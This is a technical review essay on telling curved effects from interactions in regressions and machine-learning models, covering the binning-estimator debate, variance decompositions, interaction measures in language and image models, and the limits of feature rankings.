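Political scientists often test whether the effect of x changes with z by adding the product of x and z to a regression, and then check the result with the binning estimator, which Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu proposed in 2019. It sorts the data into low, medium and high values of z, fits a separate regression in each bin and compares the slopes for x. The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn criticized both steps, first in *Interacting With Curves* (2024) and then on the blog Data Colada.

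In Simonsohn's main example, the outcome is x² − 0.5·x plus noise, and x and z have a correlation of 0.5. The outcome doesn't depend on z, yet both the product regression and the binning estimator show the slope for x rising with z. Binning doesn't prevent this because people with high z also tend to have high x, where the parabola is steeper. Simonsohn simulated 300 scenarios with curves but no interaction, and in several of them the binning estimator produced a false interaction more than 70% of the time. For the usual product regression, he reports that the rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

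He recommends a generalized additive model (GAM) instead, with a smooth curve for x, a smooth curve for z and a joint surface for whatever the curves cannot capture. The surface is the interaction, so his version isn't purely additive despite the name.

Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* that Simonsohn never defined what he wanted to estimate. They want to estimate the average slope for x among people with a given z. In his example, the slope is 2x − 0.5 and the average x at a given z is 0.5·z, so the average slope is z − 0.5, which does rise with z. They show that their preferred method, a kernel estimator that fits local regressions at each value of z, recovers this line well with 5,000 observations. They regard the binning estimator as a rough diagnostic and concede that the ordinary product regression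 is biased.

The product regression in fact answers neither side's question:

| How much does the slope for x rise per unit of z? | Answer |
|---|---|
| With x held fixed (Simonsohn) | 0 |
| With x varying as it does in the data (Hainmueller and colleagues) | 1 |
| Coefficient of the product | 0.8 |

Hainmueller and colleagues also argue that a researcher can claim z itself changes the effect of x only if z is as good as randomly assigned, which is a much stronger assumption than their own target requires. They add that GAMs cope badly with many control variables, and that the slope from a GAM depends on the value of x at which one computes it. They instead recommend methods such as double machine learning, which models both the outcome and how x depends on the other features.

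The demonstration that GAM slopes depend on x is a weaker objection than it looks. In the simulated data, the slope as a function of z is −z² when x is 0 and 1 − z² when x is 0.5. These curves differ in height but have the same shape, so both lead to the same conclusion about the interaction. The objection about control variables seems stronger, especially for observational studies that need many of them.

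Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, answers that researchers normally want to compare like with like. He imagines professors who rate PhD applicants only by the logarithm of their score on the GRE, an admissions test. Applicants with more research experience also have higher scores, where the logarithm is flatter. The binning estimator therefore gives a GRE slope of 0.25 in the low-experience bin and 0.18 in the high one, as if an extra point mattered less for experienced applicants. If foreign applicants with more experience have lower scores, the estimator shows the opposite interaction for them, although the professors use the same formula for everyone.

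*Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) formally defines two ways to compare how an exposure affects two groups, and treats both as legitimate. One compares the groups' average slopes at the exposures they actually have. The other compares their slopes at the same exposure and then averages the differences. The answers agree if the effects are straight lines or if both groups have the same distribution of exposures. Suppose that extreme temperatures harm everyone's health along the same steepening curve, but poorer people face more of them. A general rise in extreme temperatures would then harm poorer people more because they are already on a steeper part of the curve, not because richer people are better at sheltering from the heat.

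Serrano-Serrat also reanalyzed about 155,000 European survey responses on robots at work and attitudes to immigration. In the product regression, exposure to robots appeared to raise anti-immigration attitudes by 0.11 standard deviations more among highly educated people than among the less educated. With a GAM, the estimated difference was 0.33 when the groups were compared at their actual exposures and near zero when they were compared at equal exposures. Each additional unit of exposure had a smaller effect, and highly educated people were less exposed, so they were on the steeper part of the curve.

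Simonsohn's question is the right one for deciding whether a model contains a curve or an interaction. With x held fixed, the difference is always zero for an additive model, whereas the comparison used by Hainmueller and colleagues can show a large difference without any interaction. But averaging the fixed-x comparison over x can hide an interaction. If z is −1 or 1 and the outcome is z·x², the two groups' slopes differ by 4x, which averages zero for a standard normal x even though the interaction is strong.

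### Trees and networks

Flexible models can learn squares or products without an analyst supplying them, but fitting them still means choosing between the two. Suppose the true relationship is x·z plus noise with a variance of 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. A perfect product model explains 64.4% of the variance, and the best additive model explains 63.7%. Many training sets are too small to reveal such a difference. The product and additive models predict 4 and 3.9 at x = 2 and z = 2, but −4 and 3.9 at x = 2 and z = −2. The data provide almost no information about that second point, because the difference between x and z there is nearly nine standard deviations from its average.

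A decision tree can make the opposite substitution. To approximate x², it needs several splits on x. After the first split, z separates the remaining rows nearly as well as x, and noise can make the tree split on z instead. The branch then contains both features, so the fitted tree has an interaction that the true formula lacks. Oh found that random forests added small spurious interactions even to features whose true effects were additive. When two features were near-duplicates, his models used mainly one of them, which made the other look inactive.

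Selecting the right features doesn't show whether a model has learned a curve or an interaction. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) describes simulations with 200 observations and 50 features, two of which affected the outcome only through their product. SpAM, a purely additive method, performed well at finding these two features when their correlation was 0.5 or 0.9, because a squared feature could approximate the product.

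Training a second model on new data doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. Gao and Sun count an interaction as real if a model of the same kind learns it again from independent data. They point out that this includes interactions the model consistently assigns to a correlated pair rather than to the features that produce them. Replication guards against noise, but the correlation can cause the same substitution in every sample.

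### Separating interaction from dependence

König and colleagues try to separate the effects of interactions and correlation on predictive power, defined as the variance of the best possible prediction from a set of features. For two features, they subtract the power of each feature alone from the power of both together. The result equals Little and colleagues' interaction score for the same pair, which was about −2.3 for (x1 + x2)² at a correlation of 0.5. Interactions raise this difference, while correlation usually lowers it because the features share some information.

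The effects of an interaction and of dependence between features can cancel exactly. If the outcome is x + z and the features are independent, each feature predicts 50% of the variance and together they predict all of it. König and colleagues get the same percentages for x + z + √6·x·z when the features have a correlation of 0.5, because the interaction contributes 26% of the variance and dependence takes away 26%. No method that uses only the predictive power of different sets of features could distinguish these two cases.

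Their method, DIP, therefore adds another fit:

1. Fit the best additive model of the two features.
2. Treat what this model misses as the pure interaction. Its variance is the interaction's contribution.
3. Attribute the rest of the difference to dependence between the main effects.

For (x1 + x2)² at a correlation of 0.5, the difference of −2.25 splits into +1.8 from the interaction and −4.05 from dependence. With more than two features, DIP compares one feature or group with all the others, and the additive model may include interactions within the group and among the other features. This takes three additional fits, regardless of group size.

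Dependence between features can also look like an interaction. Suppose doing homework adds 4 points to an exam result and attending a review session adds 2, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Those who attended have the same average result as those who didn't, so attendance predicts nothing by itself, but it helps once we know who did the homework. Together the two features have a predictive power of 3, which is more than the sum of their separate powers, 2.25 and 0, even though there is no interaction and their effects add up.

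In a dataset of about 6,500 wines, residual sugar similarly had one of the highest scores when König and colleagues refitted the model without each feature, but it had little predictive power alone. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density had opposite effects on quality that canceled out unless the model had both features. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, but its refitting score made it look irrelevant because other features could replace it. In data on Californian house prices, by contrast, the high scores of longitude and latitude came mostly from interactions.

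DIP's definition of a pure interaction, which for two features matches the generalized functional ANOVA, assigns everything that curves could explain to the main effects. DIP therefore doesn't recover the formula behind the data. If the outcome is exactly x·z and the two features have a correlation of 0.5, DIP counts only 36% of the outcome's variance as interaction. It also doesn't separate straight main effects from curved ones, which would require a linear fit as well.

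### Marginal and conditional replacement

The choice between marginal and conditional averages also affects whether an analyst can tell x² from x·z. Marginal replacement ignores the correlation between the features, while conditional replacement preserves it. These are the centered average curves at a correlation of 0.5:

| Model | x, marginal | z, marginal | x, conditional | z, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
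| x² | x² − 1 | 0 | x² − 1 | 0.25·(z² − 1) |
| x·z | 0 | 0 | 0.5·(x² − 1) | 0.5·(z² − 1) |

Marginal replacement distinguishes the two formulas clearly. Conditional replacement gives parabolas for both features in both models.

This makes marginal replacement the better way to find out which form a fitted model uses. But two models that fit the data equally well can have completely different marginal curves, because their predictions can differ at rare combinations such as x = 2 and z = −2.

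The choice between marginal and conditional replacement also affects feature rankings. When Oh switched from marginal to conditional, Kendall's tau between the two rankings (1 means identical) ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. Oh recommends choosing based on the purpose of the explanation, and reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated.

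## Which of the two dominates in models that have been measured?

In models of tabular data, main effects usually account for most of the variance in the predictions, but researchers rarely report how much of that variance comes from curves. When they fit linear, additive and pairwise models to the same data, adding curves usually improves accuracy more than adding interactions, though there are clear exceptions. In language models, interactions between words or sentences can account for more than half of the variance.

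### Shares of variance in tabular models

Ferrere and colleagues applied their decomposition to models trained on six datasets. The models were boosted trees, an ordinary neural network, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and an additive network. The EBM is a boosted-tree model limited to main effects and ten pairs of features, and the additive network adds up one small network per feature. The table gives the share of the variance in each model's predictions that the decomposition reproduced. An asterisk means the decomposition included pairs as well as main effects.

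| Dataset | Boosted trees | Neural network | EBM | Additive network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.92* | 0.91* | 0.96* | – |
| California housing | 0.86* | 0.88 | 0.89* | 0.94 |
| Census income | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.90 | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.89* | 0.95* | 0.99* | 1.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.85* | 0.99* | 0.97* | 1.00 |
| Superconductivity | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |

Leaving aside the additive networks, main effects alone reproduced 86–94% of the variance wherever Ferrere and colleagues stopped at order 1. Some of the missing 6–14% is estimation error rather than interaction. The decomposition reproduced only 94% of the variance of the additive network for California housing, which has no interactions, and main effects and pairs reproduced only 89% for the same dataset's EBM, even though it has nothing beyond pairs. For the models with an asterisk, we can't tell how much main effects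 alone would have reproduced.

*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) avoids most of this estimation error by using a model that is easy to decompose. Each unit of the model adds up curves of single features and passes the total through another curve. This outer curve can create interactions among any number of features, but the averages that define main effects and pairwise interactions remain easy to compute. On artificial functions with known shares, the estimated shares were within 4 percentage points of the true values, except for products of five or six features.

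They fitted this model to the 35 regression tasks of the CTR23 benchmark. The median share of the predictions' variance was 95% for main effects, 5.7% for interactions between two features and 0.8% for interactions among three or more. These shares don't have to add up to 100%, because each is a separate median and the parts can overlap when features are correlated.

Neither paper separates straight main effects from curved ones, so a main-effect share of 95% could come from a nearly linear model or from one with many curved effects. The model that Cheon and colleagues fitted to house prices around Seattle has both straight and curved effects. Living area adds about 127 dollars per square foot, while the effect of building grade gets steeper toward the top grades. The effect of the year of construction averages −23,000 dollars for houses built from 1950 to 1990 and +53,000 dollars for those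 built since 2000.

### What additive models lose in accuracy

Ferrere and colleagues also report each model's accuracy, which the variance of its predictions doesn't show. They use R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains) for regression and the share of correct answers for classification. The additive network, which leaves out interactions, scored 0.10 lower than the ordinary network on the electrical-grid data (0.88 versus 0.98) and 0.05 lower on California housing (0.76 versus 0.81). On the diabetes data, both networks scored 0.73.

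Adding pairwise interactions recovers most of the accuracy that additive models lose. Based on the errors Cheon and colleagues list for CTR23, LightGBM, an unrestricted boosted-tree model, explained a median of less than one percentage point more of the variance than an EBM. The gap exceeded ten points on only four tasks: white-wine quality, protein structure, video transcoding and a robot arm (23 points). A few pairs may be enough. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBMs with four selected interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost across a collection of regression datasets.

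Models with different forms can be similarly accurate. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) built models in which every component is a single smooth hill over two features. On six benchmarks, they were about as accurate as standard additive models. A hill over two features contains main effects as well as an interaction, so it can partly reproduce the curved effects of single features. The result therefore doesn't show that the six datasets contain interactions.

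### Curves and pairs on the same data

To compare the two kinds of effect, we need a linear, an additive and a pairwise model for each dataset. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2022) reports all three for ten datasets. The additive and pairwise models here are NodeGAM and NodeGA²M, two versions of the same tree-like neural network. The first five rows give R², and the last five give AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

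| Dataset | Linear | Additive | With pairs | Gain from curves | Gain from pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.362 | 0.696 | 0.911 | 0.334 | 0.215 |
| California housing | 0.630 | 0.734 | 0.808 | 0.104 | 0.074 |
| House prices | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| Medical insurance | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.879 | −0.004 | 0.103 |
| Year of a song | 0.247 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
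| FICO (credit risk) | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.028 | −0.001 |
| Credit | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Support2 (hospital) | 0.783 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.031 | −0.002 |
| MIMIC-III (hospital) | 0.761 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.052 | 0.003 |
| Click (advertising) | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.641 | 0.026 | −0.002 |

Curved effects of single features brought the larger gain on seven datasets and pairwise interactions on two, with one tie. In the classification tasks, interactions added almost nothing. The clearest exception is medical insurance, where curves didn't help at all and interactions added ten points. This fits the interaction between smoking and body-mass index that Oh found in a medical-insurance model.

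This comparison favors curves somewhat because it adds them first, and the order mattered a great deal in the refits with correlated features. We can't reverse the order because Kim and colleagues report no linear model with products alone, and their CrossNet model adds squares and products together. Still, the bike-rental result agrees well with the surrogates that Tan and colleagues built for a bike-rental network. In those surrogates, curves reduced the squared error 1.6 times as much as pairs did, and the ratio of the two gains here is also about 1.6.

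The same tables include EBM, but its classification scores are lower than plain logistic regression's on all five datasets. An EBM can reproduce nearly any logistic regression, so the low scores are probably due to a mistake in the evaluation. The NodeGAM models are therefore the safer comparison.

### When a small share matters

In the median CTR23 task, interactions among three or more features accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in predictions. But when Cheon and colleagues deleted them, the root mean squared error rose by a median of 4.1%, and by far more on four tasks. The last column shows how large the added squared error is relative to the variance of the outcome:

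| Task | Rise in root mean squared error | Added squared error, as a share of the outcome's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Frame rates of video games | 1,981% | 0.7% |
| Video transcoding | 1,166% | 53% |
| Auction verification | 401% | 3.7% |
| Naval propulsion | 252% | 0.004% |

These shares are approximate because they combine percentage rises from one test fold with average errors over all ten. They still show that losing a tiny share of the variance can multiply a model's error. The full model for naval propulsion is so accurate that losing 0.004% of the variance more than triples its error. In video transcoding, by contrast, the deleted interactions contribute a large part of the model's predictions.

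A model trained without these interactions can lose much less accuracy than a model that has them deleted after training. On a task of predicting the noise of aircraft wings, the error was 1.10 decibels for the full model, 3.41 after the deletion and 1.55 for an EBM trained without the interactions.

An interaction that accounts for little of the variance can also change individual predictions a lot. Suppose that 5% of customers have feature A, that 5% independently have feature B, and that having both adds 10 to the model's output. If the rest of the model has a standard deviation of 5, the interaction accounts for only 0.9% of the variance. But for the one customer in 400 who has both features, it raises the prediction by 9, or nearly two standard deviations. The main effects account for the remaining 1. An auditor who dropped every interaction below 1% of the variance would underestimate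 the model's output for these customers by about 9.

### How many features fix a prediction

In *Assessing the Degree of Feature Interactions that Determine a Model Prediction*, Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) used SHAP values and a greedy search to look for the smallest set of features that determines an individual prediction. They tested three kinds of classifier on three datasets, and most predictions depended on only a subset of the features.

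They describe these sets as interactions, a term from software testing, where faults often require a particular combination of settings. But such a set doesn't have to contain an interaction in the sense used here. One of their classifiers is logistic regression, which is additive in log-odds unless someone adds product columns. If one feature adds 5 to the log-odds and the others together can subtract at most 3, that feature alone guarantees a positive total. If two features add 2 each, it takes both to outweigh the others, even though their effects are additive. The study therefore measures how concentrated the evidence for a prediction is, not whether curves or interactions dominate.

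### Words, sentences and image patches

Researchers who study language models usually treat each word or sentence as a feature that is either present or masked. Polynomial degree then has little meaning, because if x is 1 for a present word and 0 for a masked one, x² and x³ both equal x. Single features have no curved effects, so only the order of the interactions matters, meaning how many features interact. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about yes-or-no features in tables. Their CrossNet model gave smoking a large positive contribution and the square of smoking a negative one, although the two columns contain the same information.

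Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, masked random sets of words or sentences and recorded how the output changed. For film reviews, the output was a small classifier's score for positive sentiment. For two question-answering datasets, it was how likely a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was to give its original answer. The table shows how much of the output's variance over random masks the best-fitting formulas reproduced:

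| Text | Single features | With pairs | With triples | With sets of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – |

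Models predict sentiment mostly from single words, at least in short reviews, but rely much more on combinations of words to answer questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from up to three sentences, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. For the shortest HotpotQA texts, interactions account for about 62% of the variance, and 16% remains unexplained even after including interactions among up to four features.

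Kang and colleagues also developed a search method, SPEX, that handles about 1,000 features by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They report that most of the interactions involve fewer than five features, but they set the method to look for sets of up to about five, so it could easily have missed larger ones. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word scores are positive for "never" and "fails" separately, while SPEX finds the double negative. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, patches showing the dog and the ball together raise the probability of the model's caption by more than the sum of their separate effects. Patches showing different parts of the dog have negative interactions because they are partly redundant.

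*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that these interactions tend to be nested. If a set of words was among the strongest terms, the sets with one of its words removed were too, on average more than 80% of the time. About 200 terms were enough to describe a prediction, even for inputs with hundreds of words. The pattern also held for CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, with image patches and caption words as the features.

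Part of this nesting arises because random masking averages over the other words. Suppose an output is 1 only if three particular words are all present, and each word is masked half the time. The three main effects then account for 43% of the variance, the three pairs for another 43% and the triple for only 14%. Every single word and pair has its own term, although none of them changes the output unless the remaining words are present. So even the 84% for single words in short reviews doesn't mean that each word would have its effect in isolation.

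*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of network have strong low-order and high-order interactions but weak ones in between. In that paper, "order" means the number of other features present when the joint effect of a pair is measured. A strong "high-order" result can therefore come from just two features that interact when most of the input is visible, so it doesn't contradict the finding that small sets dominate. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that slightly rewording the prompt template changes low-order interactions least and high-order ones most. A large interaction found with a single prompt may therefore not persist when the wording changes.

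### Interactions between parts of a network

The features can also be parts of the model itself. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues switched off random sets of attention heads, which move information between words, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in accuracy in the last three layers than in the first three, mainly because of interactions within the same layer.

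*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) tests every combination of active branches in image networks built from residual branches, blocks whose output is added to a running signal. Interactions peaked at sets of 5 out of 8 branches in one network and 10 out of 16 in another. This looks very different from the results for words, but the study also uses a different measure. It adds up squared Harsanyi dividends, the interaction effects relative to a baseline with everything off, and these are not shares of variance. The totals also depend on how many sets there are of each size, and 8 branches form 56 sets of five but only 8 sets of one. This can't fully explain the peaks, because the number of sets is largest at four branches in the first network and eight in the second.

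The order of interactions can also change from layer to layer. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) decomposes a language model's internal activity on a task whose answer is C + B − A. The share of the interaction between A and B peaked at layer 15, and the three-way share rose sharply a few layers later. Although the answer is a sum with no interactions, the model's activity would contain a three-way interaction if each possible answer had its own pattern of activity. The pattern would be a curved function of C + B − A, so it would depend on all three inputs jointly. In the same way, (x1 + x2)² is a curve in x1 + x2 but contains an interaction between x1 and x2.

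### How the choice of datasets affects the results

Kang and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that require a model to combine parts of the text, so their results probably overstate how much interactions matter in ordinary text. Their language models were also small, and larger models may combine words differently.

Tabular benchmarks may be biased in the opposite direction, because people often build interactions into the columns before training a model. Body-mass index (BMI), for example, is weight divided by height squared, so a model given BMI needs only a main effect where a model given weight and height would need an interaction. Similarly, the California housing data in scikit-learn include average rooms per household, a ratio of two counts. A high main-effect share can therefore reflect how the data were prepared.

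Noise also affects the comparison. On the CTR23 task about wages, EBM and LightGBM had almost identical errors, and both explained only about 30% of the variance. Weak interactions are hard to learn from such data, even if they exist. The unrestricted model did much better on the robot-arm data, which come from a simulation with little noise. Results on datasets with similar noise and similarly prepared columns are therefore a better guide to what to expect from a new model than a benchmark average, which mixes very different cases.

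## Can a feature ranking reveal the mechanism?

A ranking can't reveal how features act, because it orders them only by how much they matter. For example, the curve model C and the product model P have the same ranking. Analysts still cite rankings as evidence about what a model computes, what pattern the data contain and what causes the outcome.

### Claims about the model, the data and the causes

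Suppose a sensor's reading r is a room's temperature plus an error d, and a second instrument measures d. The model r − d predicts the temperature perfectly. If the temperature and the error are independent and both have variance 1, shuffling r raises the mean squared error by 4 and shuffling d raises it by 2, so the ranking puts r first and d second.

This ranking is correct for the model, but it doesn't show that the model subtracts d. Because d by itself is unrelated to the temperature, the ranking is easy to misread as a statement about the data. It is wrong as a causal claim, since changing either reading would not warm the room.

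Statisticians call a feature like d a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance among the methods that assign importance to such features. This misleads anyone who reads a ranking as a list of features associated with the outcome, but the model does need d.

A high score doesn't even show that a feature helps predict the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts x1 − x2, where the two features are identical and the outcome is unrelated noise. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction, yet shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3. Conversely, a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome can get a score of zero, because the best prediction under squared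 error is the average, which the feature doesn't change.

As the wine data showed, a feature can be informative by itself but not once the other features are known, or informative only once they are known. Ewald and colleagues treat these as separate questions about the data, and point out that answering both takes more than one importance score. In a random forest for bike rentals, permutation importance and refitting the model without each feature in turn both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the date among the top six features, but in different orders.

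| Claim | What it needs besides a ranking |
|---|---|
| The model multiplies x1 by x2 | The model's outputs when both features change, or a functional decomposition |
| In the data, the effect of x1 depends on x2 | Accurate predictions on new data, realistic combinations of values, and agreement among other accurate models |
| Changing x1 would change the outcome by an amount that depends on x2 | An experiment, or defensible assumptions about what else influences the features and the outcome |

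"Mechanism" can also mean the steps inside a model. A network could compute T = (x1 + x2)² by squaring a sum or by adding two squares and a product. Both methods give the same output for every input, so no score based only on outputs can distinguish them. Conversely, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that make the same prediction for the same input and warns that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms.

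### Four inputs and six labels

Oh tried to describe how each feature acts in a single prediction. His method compares the case to be explained with background rows from the training data. For one feature and one background row, it runs the model on four inputs:

1. the case itself
2. the case, with this feature's value taken from the background row
3. the background row, with this feature's value taken from the case
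4. the background row itself

The standalone effect A is output 3 minus output 4. The in-context effect B is output 1 minus output 2. The effect of the remaining features, C̄, is output 2 minus output 4. The interaction effect is B − A. Oh averages each over 100 or 200 background rows and then applies these rules in order:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both negligible |
| Standalone | A and B are nearly equal |
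| Reversed | A and B have opposite signs |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size |
| Redundant | B is smaller than A, and the other features alone supply at least half of the lost effect |
| Gated | B is smaller than A, and the other features do not supply the lost effect |

By default, an effect is negligible if it is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output.

The labels distinguish the curve model C from the product model P. With standard normal features, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, x1 has A = B = 3 in C and is labeled standalone. In P it has A = 0 and B = 4, so it is labeled amplified. But the labels can't distinguish a curve from a straight line, because A equals B whenever a feature acts additively.

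### An OR rule and an AND rule with the same score

Suppose two independent features, x1 and x2, are each high half the time. An OR rule returns 1 if at least one is high, and an AND rule returns 1 only if both are. Oh compares an OR case where both features are high with an AND case where x1 is high and x2 is low. In the table, a "known" feature is fixed at its actual value, and the output is averaged over the other feature.

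| | OR, both high | AND, x1 high and x2 low |
|---|---|---|
| Both known | 1 | 0 |
| Only x1 known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only x2 known | 1 | 0 |
| Neither known | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **Pairwise interaction** | **−0.25** | **−0.25** |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| A for x1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B for x1 | 0 | 0 |
| C̄ for x1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Each interaction is the first row minus the second and third rows, plus the fourth. In both cases x1 has an effect on its own but none in context, because x2 already sets the output to 1 in the OR case and to 0 in the AND case. Oh's method labels x1 redundant in the OR case and gated in the AND case, and only C̄ distinguishes the two.

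The sign of an interaction score doesn't indicate the direction of the joint effect either. The negative adjectives, for example, had positive interactions. Tsang and colleagues therefore score the joint effect separately, as the change in output when both words are added to a blank baseline.

### Results on fitted models

Oh tested pair scores on artificial functions with eight features and known interactions. He trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network on 3,000 slightly noisy examples from each function. For a function with k interacting pairs, the table gives the share of the k highest-scored pairs that really interact. The methods in the first three rows score pairs for individual predictions, while the H-statistic scores them across the whole dataset.

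| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII (n-Shapley values) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| SHAP interaction values for trees | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Oh's pair score | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| H-statistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

When Oh averaged the first three scores over many predictions, they ranked the true pairs first for every function and model. So the models did contain the interactions, and a likely cause of the H-statistic's low results is its tendency to exaggerate trivial interactions.

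Models fitted to additive data learned spurious interactions, but these were small. When Oh analyzed the true additive formula, every method gave all pairs a score of zero. On the fitted models, the largest pair score was 4–7% of the output's standard deviation for the random forest, 4–5% for XGBoost and 1–2% for the neural network. An interaction of that size could therefore exist in the model but not in the process that generated the data.

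Oh then tested whether the scores could identify how x1 acts in functions such as AND, OR and the larger of two inputs. The sign and size of k-SII values identified amplified, reversed and standalone features almost perfectly, but never identified a redundant or gated one. The 0% score on those two types overstates the failure, because guessing between them would have been right about half the time. Oh's own labels were right for 74% of redundant features and 76% of gated ones.

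The same labels can be built from Shapley quantities. When Oh applied his rules to k-SII values and replaced C̄ with the summed attribution of all other features, overall accuracy was 84–91%, depending on the model and the exact rule, compared with 86–88% for his own method. This works because Shapley quantities contain information that a ranking discards. In the OR and AND cases, for example, x1 has the same Shapley value, but the value for x2 is 0.125 in one and −0.375 in the other.

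On real data, features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels in 45–57% of pairs. In two wine predictions, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it was labeled standalone in one and amplified in the other. Oh's reported label frequencies imply that two entries picked at random from all four datasets would have different labels about two thirds of the time. Nearly equal SHAP values therefore seem to make matching labels only a little more likely. These figures leave out inactive features and uncertain labels, which together made up three quarters of the entries.

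Oh also reports that interactions account for 42–79% of the explained effect in real models. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that main effects usually account for most of the variance, because Oh adds up absolute sizes, while variance uses squares. An interaction one third as large as the main effects would be a quarter of the total by size but only a tenth of the variance. His measure also keeps positive and negative interactions from canceling across background rows, but allows standalone effects to cancel.

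### Smoking and body-mass index

Smoking ranks first in the medical-insurance model, a random forest that explains 86% of the variance in charges. The decomposition adds to this ranking by showing how smoking's effect depends on body-mass index. For smokers, the standalone effect averages about 18,800 dollars. The interaction with body-mass index adds an average of about 7,200 dollars for smokers with an index of 30 or more and subtracts about 8,800 for other smokers. Smoking therefore adds roughly 26,000 dollars to predicted charges in the first group and 10,000 in the second.

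Oh checked these effects by switching each person's smoking status while keeping everything else the same. The resulting changes correlated at 0.96 with the in-context effects. This is good evidence about the model, although the average for heavier smokers comes from only seven people. It doesn't show what would happen to someone's medical costs if they stopped smoking, and Oh says this would require a causal analysis.

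An earlier version of the method gave smoking a standalone effect near zero because it counted such an effect only if smoking alone predicted as accurately as the full model, a much stricter condition. Even a description that goes beyond a ranking depends on how the analyst defines "acting alone".

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

A Rashomon set is the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one. These models can differ in their interactions even if the features are independent. Suppose the outcome is 0.2·x1·x2 plus noise with variance 1, and the features are standard normal. The lowest possible mean squared error is 1. If an analyst accepts errors up to 5% higher, the product's coefficient can be anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.42, so the set includes models with no interaction and models with an interaction twice as strong as the true one. Correlated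 features widen this range, because curved effects of single features can then replace part of the product.

*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much interactions vary across such a set. Its score is the increase in error from shuffling two features together, minus the increases from shuffling each separately. With squared error, the shuffling losses given earlier produce scores of 0 for C and −8 for P. But with root mean squared error, which the paper uses to illustrate the method, C would score about −1.2 even though it is additive.

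They applied the method to a neural network that predicts reoffending, using data on 7,214 defendants in Florida. For age and prior offenses, the score ranged from −0.0012 to 0.0020 among models within the accepted loss. The ranges for the other four pairs in their main comparison also included both negative and positive values. Retraining with different random seeds gave ranges roughly 100 to 200 times narrower. The wide ranges therefore show which interactions an accurate model could have, but are a poor guide to how much ordinary retraining changes them.

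The search also varies only the scale of the inputs. Li and colleagues multiply each input by a factor before it enters the network, and change the factors until the loss becomes too large. This can strengthen or weaken an interaction, but it cannot turn an additive model into one with interactions. A wider search is hard because there are so many possible models. Ten yes-or-no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth 4 (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*).

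Rankings vary across accurate models too. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), the importance of one feature about prior offenses was near 0 or near 1 in most near-optimal decision trees, but mostly between 0.25 and 0.6 in models from a broader set of classes. *Signal or noise?* trained networks on heart recordings with different random seeds and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between their attributions. The networks were all accurate but could compute different functions, so each attribution could be right for its own network. Even a stable attribution wouldn't reveal the mechanism, because a highlighted section of a heartbeat could matter for its timing, height or shape.

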